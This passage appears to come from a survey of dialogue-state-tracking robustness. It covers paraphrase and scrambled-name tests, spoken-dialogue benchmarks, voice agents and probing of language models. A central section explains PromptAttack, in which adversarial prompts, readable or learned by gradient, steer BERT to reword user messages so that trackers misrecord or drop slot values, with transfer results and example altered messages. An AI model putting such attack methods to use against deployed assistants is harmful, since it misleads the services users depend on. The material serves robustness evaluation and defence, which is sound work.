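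|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.17 | 55.47 | 76.13 | 79.06 |
| Paraphrase | 40.27 | 42.11 | 64.89 | 71.13 |
| More words | 38.21 | 40.02 | 65.71 | 69.36 |
| Fewer words | 37.18 | 38.28 | 63.61 | 69.89 |
| Typing errors | 22.73 | 23.30 | 57.77 | 63.17 |
| Speech errors | 36.81 | 39.02 | 70.48 | 72.33 |

Typing errors hurt performance the most, even though the workers were supposed to leave the slot values unchanged. These errors cut SOLOIST's JGA by 57% but its combined score by only 24%, so the system still gave acceptable replies in many turns where its state was wrong.

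Adversarial training raised every score in the table, but it didn't make state tracking more robust. Clean JGA rose by 2.3 points and the altered scores by 0.6 to 2.2, so the gaps between them grew slightly. The results were better on the combined score, where the gap for paraphrases shrank from 11.2 points to 7.9. Some of the improvement may come from the adversarial version's 100,000 additional training steps.

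The method also lowered the F1 score for detecting out-of-domain messages from 96.18 to 89.94. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model trained to tolerate disturbances also becomes more tolerant of messages it should reject.

RADDLE reports only averages, and readers can infer almost nothing about consistency from JGA scores of 53% and 40%. SOLOIST could have got both the original and the paraphrased form right for anywhere from 0% to 40% of turns.

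### Why paraphrase costs 2 points in one study and 26 in another

| Study | Paraphrases | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | translation into German and back | JGA | at most 2 points |
| Liu and colleagues | language model, 74% of words changed | F1 on single messages | 4.9 points (BERT) |
| Peng and colleagues | crowd workers | JGA | 12.9 points (SOLOIST) |
| Cho and colleagues | same as Liu and colleagues | clean JGA minus cJGA | 26.1 points (TripPy), 9.5 points (BART-DST) |

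The measure explains only a little of the difference for TripPy, which Li and colleagues also tested. Cho and colleagues don't give TripPy's ordinary JGA on paraphrases, but it can be estimated from their two definitions of cJGA. In the main version of the paper, TripPy gets 36.2% of all turns right in both the original and the paraphrase. In the workshop version, such turns make up 55.2% of those it gets right in at least one form, which implies that about 65.6% of all turns are right in at least one form. Subtracting the 26.1% that are right only in the original leaves about 39.5% right when paraphrased, 23 points below the clean score. This assumes that TripPy's answers to the paraphrases were nearly the same in both versions, which is plausible because its clean score differed by only 0.1 points.

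Most of the difference probably comes from how much of the conversation changed. Li and colleagues reworded only the latest user message. They skipped turns in which the user stated no requirement and kept the original wording if no paraphrase contained the right values, so some of their "paraphrased" turns were identical to the originals. They also preferred candidates with the highest probability under the translation models, which tends to favour conservative wording.

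LAUG also rewords the user's earlier messages, so small losses build up. BERT kept about 95% of its F1 on single paraphrased messages. By the middle of a conversation, a MultiWOZ user has expressed about six dialogue acts, and compounding the loss over all six leaves about 73% (0.948⁶). That alone would lower TripPy from 62% to about 45%, most of the way to the estimated 39.5%.

The 2-point figure is best read as the effect of lightly rewording one message, so it is not good evidence that trackers can handle users who phrase a whole conversation differently. RADDLE's 12.9-point drop comes from human-written paraphrases, but its systems had very little training data, so a fully trained tracker might lose less.

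Filtering can also increase the measured drop in performance. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) kept only paraphrases that changed the model's prediction, then relabelled them by hand. As with any adversarial search, the error rate on these examples doesn't show how often paraphrases in general cause errors.

Newer studies often use a language model to check whether rewording preserves meaning. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), gpt-5.4 rated 50 pairs for each kind of rewording. It flagged no changed or broken intent in the hardest kind, reworded descriptions of tool parameters, but with only 50 pairs, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6%.

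Rewording can also lower scores on standalone questions, where errors can't build up over a conversation. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter language models lost 6 to 10 points on ARC, a set of such questions, when the wording was changed. Those models are small by current standards.

### Is "mbadgceir" a fair test?

A person who received a request for a train from "mbadgceir" could write the word down correctly, so the input is valid as a test of copying. Cho and colleagues sensibly used scrambled names because some of the trackers had already been trained on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, the obvious source of real replacements.

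But a good clerk might recognize the scrambled word as Cambridge and ask whether the customer had mistyped it. A tracker that silently corrected the word would be marked wrong. Scrambling also removes clues that real names provide, such as "guest house" or "college", and produces letter sequences that a language model has rarely generated.

Realistic names give different results from scrambled ones. When Qian and colleagues replaced MultiWOZ's names with real ones, BART still got 27.0% of turns right, while BART-DST had a cJGA of 9.8% on scrambled names. This is only rough evidence that scrambled names are harder, because cJGA is the stricter measure. More importantly, Li and colleagues found that realistic new values hurt TripPy about as much as the two trackers that generate values, so copying gave TripPy no clear advantage there.

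Peng and colleagues found that extra training on dialogue data helped with new values in the reminder domain, where SOLOIST reached a JGA of 69.05% and GPT-2 without that training reached 28.28%. On CheckDST's scrambled names, SOLOIST's extra training gave it an advantage of less than one point over BART-DST. The tests differ in domain and underlying model, but the results suggest that a tracker can learn to handle unfamiliar names without being able to copy arbitrary strings.

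Scrambled names are a fair test for a service that must record booking references or unusual surnames letter by letter. Real names from another city would be a better test for a service that mostly needs to recognise new restaurants.

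## The PromptAttack experiment: wordings chosen because they mislead a tracker

CoCo, LAUG and CheckDST alter messages without testing how any particular tracker responds. PromptAttack, by Dong and colleagues, uses wordings chosen because they mislead a tracker, while keeping the words that carry slot values. A request for a cheap restaurant should still contain "cheap", but the words around it change so that the tracker misses the price or records a different one.

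### Average case and worst case

Random alterations measure the average case, which is how often a tracker gets a request right in a typical wording. A worst-case test counts a request as handled only if the tracker gets it right in every wording:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{w \in W(x)}\left[c(w)\right], \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_{w \in W(x)} c(w)\right]$$

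A worst-case score counts a request as correct only if the tracker gets every valid wording tested right. The consistent JGA in CheckDST is a worst-case score over only two wordings, and larger sets give much lower scores. If a tracker fails on 5% of wordings, independently of one another, it fails on at least one of 10 wordings for 40% of requests, and on at least one of 50 for 92%. A worst-case score therefore means little unless you know how many wordings were tested.

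General language models can score very differently depending on how a query is worded. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a 45-point gap for the 2023 model Llama-2-70B-chat between the best and worst of several equivalent versions of each query. The model's worst-case score was 9.38%. Finding the worst case takes many queries that adapt to the model's earlier answers, so *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, used only mild changes such as common misspellings.

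PromptAttack falls between the two. It aims for wordings that make the tracker fail, but it doesn't try many versions of each message and keep the worst. Its scores also include altered messages that the tracker handled correctly, so a more thorough search would probably lower the scores.

### Two stages, and what each needs from the tracker

The first stage finds an adversarial prompt, a short piece of input placed in front of the user's message. In the second stage, a program blanks out some of the message's words, and BERT fills the blanks using the prompt as context. The program then removes the prompt and gives the tracker only the altered message. The program is not supposed to blank out slot values, words related to the slots, or very common words such as "the".

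One variant uses a readable prompt. For "I am looking for cheap food", it replaces the tracker's predicted value with a different one for the same slot and writes "belief states: restaurant-price range = expensive". Putting this prompt before the message should make BERT more likely to choose words that go with an expensive restaurant.

The other variant learns its prompt, a sequence of 5 to 15 vectors (lists of numbers in the form the tracker uses for words). It looks for the vectors p that increase the tracker's error L as much as possible over all the training messages u:

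$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[L\big(B,\ f(p; e_u)\big)\right]$$

Here B is the correct state, e_u is the message in numerical form, and f is the tracker. A second version of the learned prompt pushes the tracker towards an empty state, so that it leaves out what the user asked for.

Only the readable prompt can be made with just the tracker's output, though the abstract describes the whole method this way. To learn the other prompts, Dong and colleagues fed vectors directly into TripPy and adjusted them according to how its error changed. This leaves TripPy's parameters fixed but requires access to the inside of the model, which someone who can only send messages to a booking service doesn't have. The method probably also works better because TripPy and the program that fills the blanks use the same version of BERT, so vectors tuned on one have a similar meaning in the other.

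Dong and colleagues used TripPy to prepare all the attacks, then gave the same messages to other trackers. Preparing the attacks required no access to the other trackers.

### What happened to the scores

These are the JGA scores on MultiWOZ 2.1. "Unsteered filling" means BERT filled the blanks without a prompt, and the last column gives each tracker's score under the most damaging of PromptAttack's three variants.

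| Tracker | Clean | LAUG paraphrase | Unsteered filling | LAUG disfluency | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 61.3% | 60.3% | 58.9% | 56.5% | 52.0% |
| TripPy with CoCo data | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.1% | 56.1% | 52.8% |
| SimpleTOD | 56.0% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 38.8% | 25.0% |
| TRADE | 49.4% | 48.8% | 45.9% | 31.7% | 35.7% |

The success rate, meaning the share of altered messages that misled the tracker, was 18.2% for TripPy, 60.0% for SimpleTOD and 34.1% for TRADE.

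The steering made a clear difference. PromptAttack lowered TripPy's score by 9.3 points, while unsteered filling, which changed the same share of words (28.1%), lowered it by 2.4. The comparison isn't perfect, because the unsteered version also picked the least likely of BERT's top 20 suggestions for each blank. A run with a random prompt would have been a cleaner control.

The attacks were designed against TripPy, but they transferred well and hurt SimpleTOD and TRADE more. Those two trackers also lost more to unsteered filling, so they seem more fragile in general. Training TripPy on CoCo's generated requests, which had helped it so much on CoCo's own test, did not protect it against these attacks.

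SimpleTOD's 25.0% calls for some caution because only one of the two learned variants produced it. The other left SimpleTOD at 37.4%, and the readable prompt left it at 38.9%. On the other three trackers, the two learned variants were never more than 1.3 points apart. The paper doesn't explain why SimpleTOD differs, and 37% to 39% may be a better guide to what this kind of attack does to it.

The paper's introduction also says that PromptAttack lowers every tracker's accuracy the most, but this is wrong for TRADE. LAUG's simple disfluencies reduced TRADE's accuracy to 31.7%, four points lower than PromptAttack's best result. An asterisk in the results marks the disfluency baseline as introducing new slot values, which are the wrong values in LAUG's self-corrections, such as "galleria" in "galleria nope, adc theatre". PromptAttack isn't meant to add values, and the claim does hold against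 the baselines that don't add any. Still, LAUG's fixed recipe, which makes no use of TRADE, lowered its accuracy more than a learned attack did, and real customers do correct themselves.

LAUG's paraphrases lowered TripPy's score by only 1 point here, compared with an estimated 23 in CheckDST. Dong and colleagues say they altered only the current message, so the smaller drop is further evidence that the larger one built up over the conversation.

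### "An uh, expensive, cheap restaurant"

The paper illustrates its idea with the message "Oh, I am looking for an uh, expensive, cheap restaurant", and treats "cheap" as the correct price. Most people would probably guess that the speaker had corrected a slip and wanted somewhere cheap, but no "sorry" or "I mean" marks a correction, and a careful clerk would ask. A tracker has to record a value, so recording "expensive" here is weak evidence of a fault.

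The example also illustrates the method poorly, because PromptAttack replaces existing words one for one and could not have inserted "uh, expensive". The sentence looks much more like one of LAUG's disfluencies.

Clearly marked corrections are a fairer test. For *Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (2025), Chen and Huang built 8,001 dialogues with such corrections from MultiWOZ 2.2. In one, the user asks about colleges, then says it should have been a park, and later asks the model which type of attraction they wanted. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and the other models tested often failed to use the latest value, and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5. Those models are now out of date, but the result shows that the difficulty wasn't limited to small trackers or ambiguous sentences.

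PromptAttack's output varies widely in quality. In one message, "the address of the adc theatre" became "the support of the adc theatre", and TripPy no longer recorded the theatre's name. The English is odd, but anyone could still identify the theatre, so this is a genuine failure. "The restaurant is for six as well" became "for six as t", and the tracker lost the party size, which is also a genuine failure.

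Other messages changed what the user wanted. The paper lists ten successful attacks in an error analysis, including these:

| Original words | Altered words | Label | Tracker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a three star place" | "a three some place" | stars = 3 | no star rating |
| "interesting boats" | "fishing boats" | type = boats | fishing boat |
| "arriving at 10:15" | "university at 10:15" | arrival = 10:15 | departure = 10:15 |
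| "departing from cambridge" | "departing from cambridge street" | departure = cambridge | cambridge street |

In the second and fourth rows, the tracker's answer is arguably better than the label. On a strict reading, only three of the ten altered messages still clearly support their labels. The ten are not a random sample, since Dong and colleagues chose them to explain the low human ratings. They acknowledge that the method should do more to protect words such as "star" and "leaves". But invalid messages would also make the attacks appear to transfer, because even a perfect tracker would be marked wrong on them.

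The underlying problem is that BERT picks words that fit the sentence but may not preserve its meaning. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) makes this point about similar attacks on text classifiers, after a study in which crowd workers judged the substituted words.

### What the human ratings cover

Three computer science graduate students rated 50 original messages and 100 altered messages that had misled the tracker. They used a scale of 1 to 5 to score grammar and how well each altered message preserved the original meaning. Half of the altered messages had 7.7% of their words changed. The other half had 28.1% changed, which was every word the method was allowed to change.

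| Words changed | Average number | TripPy's JGA | Success rate | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 1.0 | 58.9% | 4.9% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 15.2% | 2.3 | 56.4% | 9.7% | not rated | not rated |
| 28.1% | 4.4 | 52.0% | 18.2% | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The paper reports both strong attacks and well-preserved meaning, but for different messages. Changing one word mostly preserved the meaning and lowered TripPy's score by only 2.4 points. The 9.3-point loss comes from messages that scored 3.3 for preserving meaning.

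The average rating only sets an upper limit on how many messages were valid. With an average of 3.3 and a minimum score of 1, at most 77% of the messages can have scored 4 or more. Counting only those as valid would reduce the success rate against TripPy from 18.2% to at most 14%. This estimate is approximate because the sample had only 50 messages, and the listed examples suggest that the true figure is lower.

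Invalid messages probably don't explain the whole effect, though, because messages with unsteered filling scored only 2.8 for meaning and still did far less damage.

Ratings of meaning can also be unreliable. LAUG's paraphrases scored 2.6, although annotators in the LAUG study had judged nearly all of them reasonable. The students may have marked them down for sharing few words with the originals. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people asked about similarity can make the reverse mistake and approve a changed meaning because only a few words differ. A better check for a tracker would be to have people fill in the dialogue state from the altered message alone. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses this approach for text classification, comparing the label people give an altered text with the original label.

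The automatic measure of fluency was perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model (here GPT-2). Lower scores mean more natural text. The heavily altered messages scored 177.6, almost the same as the originals at 173.7. The grammar scores that students gave fell from 4.8 to 3.8, so the students noticed problems that perplexity did not reflect. That is unsurprising, because one language model had chosen the words for being likely and another scored how likely they were.

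### Adversarial training raised accuracy, not robustness

Dong and colleagues also ran the attacks on the training dialogues, added the results to the training data and retrained TripPy. Its JGA on the clean test set rose from 61.3% to 67.3%. This gain shows that TripPy got better at tracking ordinary MultiWOZ messages, but it doesn't show whether TripPy became more resistant to attack.

The strongest attack lowered the retrained tracker's score from 67.3% to 56.8%, a loss of 10.5 points, compared with 9.3 before retraining. The attack's success rate hardly changed, going from 18.2% to 18.5%. RADDLE's adversarial training had a similar effect on state tracking.

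The gain in clean accuracy may not depend on the messages being adversarial either. Under TripPy's own scoring rules, the retrained tracker scores 60.56%, almost the same as TripPy when trained with CoCo's ordinary generated requests.

### Targeted tests of newer systems

No published test seems to target a language-model tracker on MultiWOZ in this way. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* adds a second speaker to the conversations, and *Interpretable and Robust Dialogue State Tracking via Natural Language Summarization with LLMs* (2025) replaces 10% or 20% of the words at random, but neither chooses its changes for their effect on the model.

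The closest recent work is *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), which tests in-car assistants. It describes each request by 13 features, such as the type of venue, the minimum rating, politeness, slang and missing words. These features allow over 11 million combinations, and a run covers about 1,000 tests. A language model turns each combination it tests into a short request, the assistant answers, and another model judges the answer. The program then recombines and mutates the features of the requests that came closest to causing a failure. The search needs only the assistant's output.

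The search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baseline methods across three systems, one of them an industrial assistant from BMW. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), the same researchers added assistants that control functions such as the windows and climate, and ran over a million tests. Guided search again found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly all configurations. A version that rewarded requests unlike earlier failures found fewer failures in total but more types of them, which is probably more useful to someone trying to fix the system.

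These results make it unlikely that newer language models have removed the weak spots that a search can exploit. But the search also varies what the user asks for, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording. An unusual combination of venue and rating may be a harder request however it is worded. The language model that judges the answers can also make mistakes.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) also keeps the meaning of a request fixed, but it uses factual questions instead of bookings. It trains a model to write paraphrases that make another model answer wrongly. It measures a typical case by counting failures on a single paraphrase, and a small worst case by counting failures on at least one of five. The paraphrases that caused failures were similar in length and grammatical complexity to those that didn't, so screening out long or complicated messages wouldn't catch them. *Intent-Preserving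 Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends the search from single messages to whole conversations.

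## Spoken dialogue: the same tasks heard through speech recognition

PromptAttack searches for wordings that mislead a tracker, but a speech recogniser produces such wordings by accident. Callers also hesitate and leave numbers unfinished. LAUG tested single utterances with these problems, mostly using synthetic voices. Three later collections contain whole conversations.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust R U?*, recorded people talking about trips to San Francisco for the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), a public research competition. For the eleventh challenge, Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022), in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, made a spoken version of MultiWOZ. Si, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *SpokenWOZ*, recorded phone calls between people playing a tourist and an agent.

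| Collection | Who speaks | Kind of speech | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC10 | pairs of people | spontaneous, from a written goal | 107 conversations, about 4 hours |
| Spoken MultiWOZ | synthetic voices for training, synthetic voices and crowd workers for testing | the user's lines, read aloud or paraphrased | MultiWOZ's own dialogues |
| SpokenWOZ | 250 people, by telephone | spontaneous, from a written goal | 5,700 conversations, 249 hours |

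### What speech changes

Hesitations and misheard words often occur together. One DSTC10 user said "ummm" and "uhhh" while asking for a hotel in the expensive price range, and the recogniser transcribed "price range" as "pressure engine". Numbers also cause problems. In spoken MultiWOZ, "031" was transcribed as "thirty-on", and people say "1:15 pm" where the label is 13:15.

Callers also leave some details for the listener to infer. In SpokenWOZ, one caller wants a booking for "me, my parents and my grandparents", which means five people. Another says that today is Friday and that they will arrive tomorrow, which means Saturday.

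Callers give long values in pieces. One SpokenWOZ caller gives an ID number four digits at a time, starting with 5258. The recogniser drops the final 8, but the agent reads back all four digits, so the missing one is still in the conversation. The caller continues with 5763 and 7525, corrects the last digit to a 4, and finishes with "double 9 0 3". The tracker has to add digits, replace one and expand "double 9".

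### From a misheard town to a failed search

Soltau and colleagues list the town name "moxee", transcribed as "marcy", among their recogniser's errors. If a caller asks for a train to Moxee on Friday, the transcript reads "a train to marcy on friday". A tracker that copies values from the transcript then records train-destination = marcy, without making any error of its own. The system searches for trains to Marcy and tells the caller that there are none. If the database does contain a Marcy, the caller may end up with a ticket to the wrong town.

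One common repair is to replace the recorded name with the closest name in the database. This works for "kinbray", which differs from Kinbrae by one letter, but probably not for "marcy", which shares only its first letter with Moxee. A tracker that generates values can sometimes repair names by itself, but *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn* (2023) reports that this happened only when the transcript was fairly close, and that even then it often failed.

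### 107 conversations about San Francisco

Kim and colleagues tested TripPy, trained on written MultiWOZ, on their recordings. The speech recogniser got about 24% of the users' words wrong. TripPy's joint goal accuracy was 54.27% on written MultiWOZ and 0.43% on the recordings, where it was correct on four of the 936 turns tested.

A score that close to zero says little about what went wrong, so their F1 scores for the individual values are more useful:

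| Input to TripPy | F1 on values |
|---|---|
| Written MultiWOZ | 90.8 |
| San Francisco, transcribed by people | 48.6 |
| San Francisco, users' speech transcribed by the recogniser | 43.2 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the change of city and the spoken style matter as much as recognition errors. Their figures suggest that they matter more, because TripPy lost 42 of the 48 points even with perfect transcripts.

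Those 42 points still reflect two causes. The speakers hesitate and ramble, which MultiWOZ's typists don't. The data also covers 855 hotels, restaurants and attractions that TripPy was not trained on, and its hotel areas include "fisherman's wharf", whereas MultiWOZ uses values such as "centre" and "north". A test on typed conversations about San Francisco would have separated the two causes.

The loss attributed to speech recognition errors, about 5 points, is probably too low as a general estimate. If a tracker already misses a name such as Fisherman's Wharf in a perfect transcript, recognition errors can't lower its score on that name any further.

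### New names and speech make each other worse

Spoken MultiWOZ allows a cleaner separation because the same dialogues exist in typed and spoken form. Soltau and colleagues first changed the times and names in the development and test sets, taking destinations from a list of 12,655 American cities and restaurants from New York. Even in typed form, the new values cut the JGA of one ordinary text-generating tracker from 55.4% to 20.8%. For example, when the user said "i want to go to new york", the tracker gave the destination as Cambridge.

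They then trained this kind of tracker on about 100 times as much data, with varied names that don't appear in the test. The table compares its JGA with that of the ordinary version on the original names:

| Names in the test | Typed | Spoken | Spoken, after training on recognised speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 47.2% | 56.0% |
| New | 41.7% | 24.1% | 25.6% |

Speech input reduced the number of turns the tracker got right by 19% with the original names, and retraining recovered most of the loss. With new names the reduction was 42%, and retraining hardly helped. This is probably because a tracker that has memorised the name Cambridge can write "cambridge" even when the transcript is garbled, but can't do the same for an unfamiliar name.

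The comparison is a little rough because the second row uses paraphrased human speech, while the first may come from an easier kind of recording. But a similar tracker tested with new names lost a third of its correct turns even on synthetic speech, so the kind of recording can't explain the whole difference.

A much larger tracker, with 11 billion parameters, handled new names better. The new names lowered its score on typed messages from 57.8% to 43.1%, and the varied training data raised it to 52.8%. When crowd workers read the same messages aloud, the score fell to 27.9%. Speech was therefore a far bigger problem for this tracker than new names were, the reverse of what the San Francisco figures suggest for TripPy. I would put more weight on this result because the tracker could handle the typed version.

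Paraphrasing lowered the score only slightly further, from 27.9% to 26.1%, perhaps because the workers could see the original message and had to keep its names and times. The recordings are also cleaner than real calls. Soltau and colleagues discarded those that their recogniser transcribed too badly, and they say that natural self-corrections are rare. The best of the 11 competition entries still reached only 37.9%.

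### SpokenWOZ: long, unscripted calls

Si and colleagues kept MultiWOZ's database and most of its slots, so these calls are also about Cambridge. They added a profile domain, in which the agent collects the caller's name, phone number, email address, ID number and number plate. The speakers came from Canada, Singapore, China and South Africa. Only 250 of 1,520 applicants passed a test of whether they could complete the task and sound natural. The researchers also removed calls that failed to meet the goal, so, as in MultiWOZ, no caller in the collection gives up.

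SPACE, a language model pretrained on conversations, had a JGA of 57.5% on written MultiWOZ and 22.7% on SpokenWOZ. The best SpokenWOZ system in 2023 combined SPACE with audio features and reached 25.65%. TripPy scored 14.8%, which is unsurprising because it copies values from the dialogue, and speakers may never have said the value in one piece.

Values spread over several turns account for only a small part of the difficulty, since the best score rose just to 28.15% when those slots were left out. Length probably matters more. A SpokenWOZ call has about 36 turns, counting both speakers, while a MultiWOZ dialogue has fewer than 14, so a tracker has many more chances to make an error that persists. *The Speech-LLM Takes It All* (El Ghazal, Caubrière and Vielzeuf, 2025) reports that its trackers did well in the first five turns and got almost nothing right by turn 40.

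### Current scores

Newer trackers connect a speech encoder, which turns audio into numerical features, directly to a language model. Vendrame, Yusuf and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Speech And Text Training*, trained Google's Gemma models this way. They wanted to know whether written dialogues could stand in for recordings that are expensive to collect. These are the test scores for their largest model, Gemma-3-12B, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they only prompted:

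| Model and training | SpokenWOZ | Spoken MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SpokenWOZ speech | 42.6% | 16.6% |
| Gemma, SpokenWOZ speech and MultiWOZ text | 43.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemma, MultiWOZ speech | 20.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemma, MultiWOZ speech and SpokenWOZ text | 42.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no training on either | 26.5% | 20.8% |

The 23.5% is therefore the score of a model trained on MultiWOZ text but no MultiWOZ speech. When its training includes MultiWOZ speech, the same model reaches 32.4%. Gemini's scores are a weak guide to what current general models can do, because they depend on the prompt and Google has since replaced that model.

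The most surprising result is in the fourth row, where Gemma did almost as well on SpokenWOZ's calls without the recordings in its dialogue training as with them. It had mostly lacked familiarity with the conversations and their contents. The text carried some traces of speech, though, because it came from running the recogniser Whisper on the calls.

Trackers also score higher on spontaneous telephone calls than on messages read aloud, which seems odd. Names are a likely reason. SpokenWOZ's training and test calls draw on the same Cambridge database, while spoken MultiWOZ tests trackers on American names that its training data lacks. El Ghazal and colleagues' error analysis fits this explanation. On SpokenWOZ, their tracker rarely wrote the wrong hotel, restaurant or attraction name, and more often left a name out or added one that didn't belong. Callers' own names and ID numbers, which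 no database lists in advance, remained very hard to track.

The tracker from El Ghazal and colleagues has the highest SpokenWOZ score, 45.52%, in a September 2026 comparison by Lee and Pfister in *AVERT*. It receives the audio of the conversation, up to a length limit, instead of a transcript of the earlier turns, so a recognition error in one turn doesn't become part of the input to the next.

Without lenient matching of names, that score falls by about 3.5 points to 41.99%. *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain, from 38.76% to 42.17%, from replacing each predicted name with the nearest one in the database. Whether this is fair depends on which names the service can look up. A hotel booking line has a list of hotels, but not of its callers' surnames.

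### Why fewer wrong words need not mean better tracking

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the speaker said. Every word counts the same, so a transcript with a lower word error rate can be worse for the task. For example, the request "hello i am looking for a train to moxee on friday please" has 12 words. If the recogniser's only mistake is to write "marcy" for "moxee", the word error rate is 8%, but the booking fails. The booking still succeeds if the recogniser shortens "i am" to "i'm" and drops "please", although the rate is then 25%.

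Vendrame and colleagues' smallest Gemma model shows the same thing on spoken MultiWOZ's validation set:

| Training | Word error rate | Entity error rate | JGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpokenWOZ speech | 15.7% | 47.1% | 15.1% |
| SpokenWOZ speech and MultiWOZ text | 10.3% | 46.1% | 19.0% |
| MultiWOZ speech | 10.2% | 14.8% | 28.6% |

Adding text removed a third of the word errors but almost none of the errors on entities, such as names, and JGA rose by only 4 points. The last two models have practically the same word error rate but differ by nearly 10 points in JGA. Entity errors may not explain that whole gap, since the third model was also better at deciding which slots to fill.

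JGA can also rise a lot when word error rate barely changes. On SpokenWOZ, adding text to a model trained on MultiWOZ speech lowered its word error rate only from 37.4% to 36.0%, but its entity error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.6% and its JGA rose from 20.5% to 30.6%.

A better recogniser helps if it gets more of the important words right. When Soltau and colleagues switched to Whisper, the word error rate on read speech fell from 13.0% to 8.9%, and their largest tracker's joint goal accuracy on paraphrased speech rose from 30.9% to 34.3%.

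Correcting the state afterwards has limits, because the right value is often missing from the transcript. Lee and Pfister found that the transcript contained it for only 21% of the slots their text-based corrector got wrong. The other 79% include misheard names, values the model invented, and things the caller only implied. Their own method compares the values predicted over the whole call and checks them against the audio. If one turn has "lester" and several others have "leicester", it can restore the city. The method raised JGA from 38.34% to 40.13%, and the audio check contributed 0.4 points of the gain.

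### Agents that can ask the caller to spell

All these tests use recorded conversations, so a tracker can't confirm an uncertain name with the user, as a voice agent can in a live conversation. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 278 customer-service tasks with simulated callers. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. Three voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. Mishearing explains only part of the gap between text and voice, because GPT-5 could reason at length before answering, while the voice agents had to reply at once.

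*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) removes most of the reasoning from the tasks. In its basic task, the agent calls a customer to fill in one missing field, such as a name or an email address. The simulated customer spells accurately when asked and corrects mistakes. A text agent passed all 200 tasks. In ordinary conditions, the voice agents passed 64% of the tasks with easy values and 44% of those with hard ones. Depending on the agent, only 14% to 41% of tasks succeeded in all three conditions: ordinary, noisy and full of interruptions.

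Variation between runs accounts for part of the lower figure. One agent, instructed to spell and confirm everything, passed about 75% of tasks in each of three ordinary runs, but only 51.5% of tasks in all three. Replacing two of those runs with runs under the harder conditions lowered this to 38.5%. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) points out that errors on noisy speech are not necessarily caused by noise.

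When the agents checked a wrong value with the user, they ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time, depending on the agent. Some kept the wrong value or replaced it with another wrong one. Strict instructions to spell, read back and confirm raised the share of tasks passed in all three conditions to between 37% and 54%, and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

Without those instructions, the agents passed 60% of the tasks involving dates in all three conditions, 30% of those involving people's names and under 2% of those involving medicines. They had no list of medicines to check against. Checking what the agent heard against a pharmacy's list would probably prevent many of these errors, though a near match to the wrong drug would be worse than no match.

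## Language models that keep no explicit dialogue state

If a dialogue state tracker writes "marcy" when the caller said "Moxee", a tester can see the mistake in the tracker's record. Language models that query the database directly from the conversation, like those Dokme and Heck studied, don't produce such a record.

Before each search, the models get up to the last 64 lines of the conversation and an instruction to write the search constraints on one line. For a restaurant booking, a model might write "domain: restaurant; area: centre; food: british". A program runs the query on MultiWOZ's database and shows the model up to three matches, and the model then writes a reply. At the next search, the model starts again from the text of the conversation.

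### What a tester can still score

Testers can still use joint goal accuracy (JGA) if the system's calls contain the same fields as the dialogue state. In *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models track the state through function calls and scored the result by JGA. Dokme and Heck's main measure is similar. They use exact-query accuracy, the share of queries that match the reference query for the user's current request.

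But an agent doesn't make a call at every turn. If it asks about the price range before searching, it may have understood everything so far, but there is no call to compare with the reference state. Different calls can also be equally good. For example, an agent could search for all British restaurants and pick out the central ones itself. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) points out that JGA needs one reference path through the conversation and fails when several are legitimate.

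By contrast, a judge that reads only the conversation can miss errors in the recorded state. For example, an agent can confirm a booking without having recorded the number of people. SAGE therefore checks how the recorded state changes at each turn. On 250 MultiWOZ turns, about half with a deliberately inserted fault, it detected faults with an F1 of 86.6, compared with 79.7 for the best GPT-4.1 judge. The test favours SAGE, because the faults were of the four kinds it looks for. Still, giving the GPT-4.1 judges the recorded state didn't improve their F1, and lowered it by up to 9 points.

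### Where the user's requirements are inside the model

Dokme and Heck investigated where a language model holds the user's requirements when it keeps no explicit dialogue state. They tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 or early 2025, on MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD).

A language model represents each position in its input as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear readout is a simple formula that tries to recover one fact from that list. For a slot s, it computes

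$$p_s = \sigma(w_s \cdot h + b_s)$$

Here h is the list of numbers at one position, w_s is a list of weights, b_s is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers fit the weights on some dialogues and test them on others. A readout that works shows that the fact is present at that position in an easily accessible form, but not that the model uses it. If the readout fails, the fact may still be there in a more complicated form.

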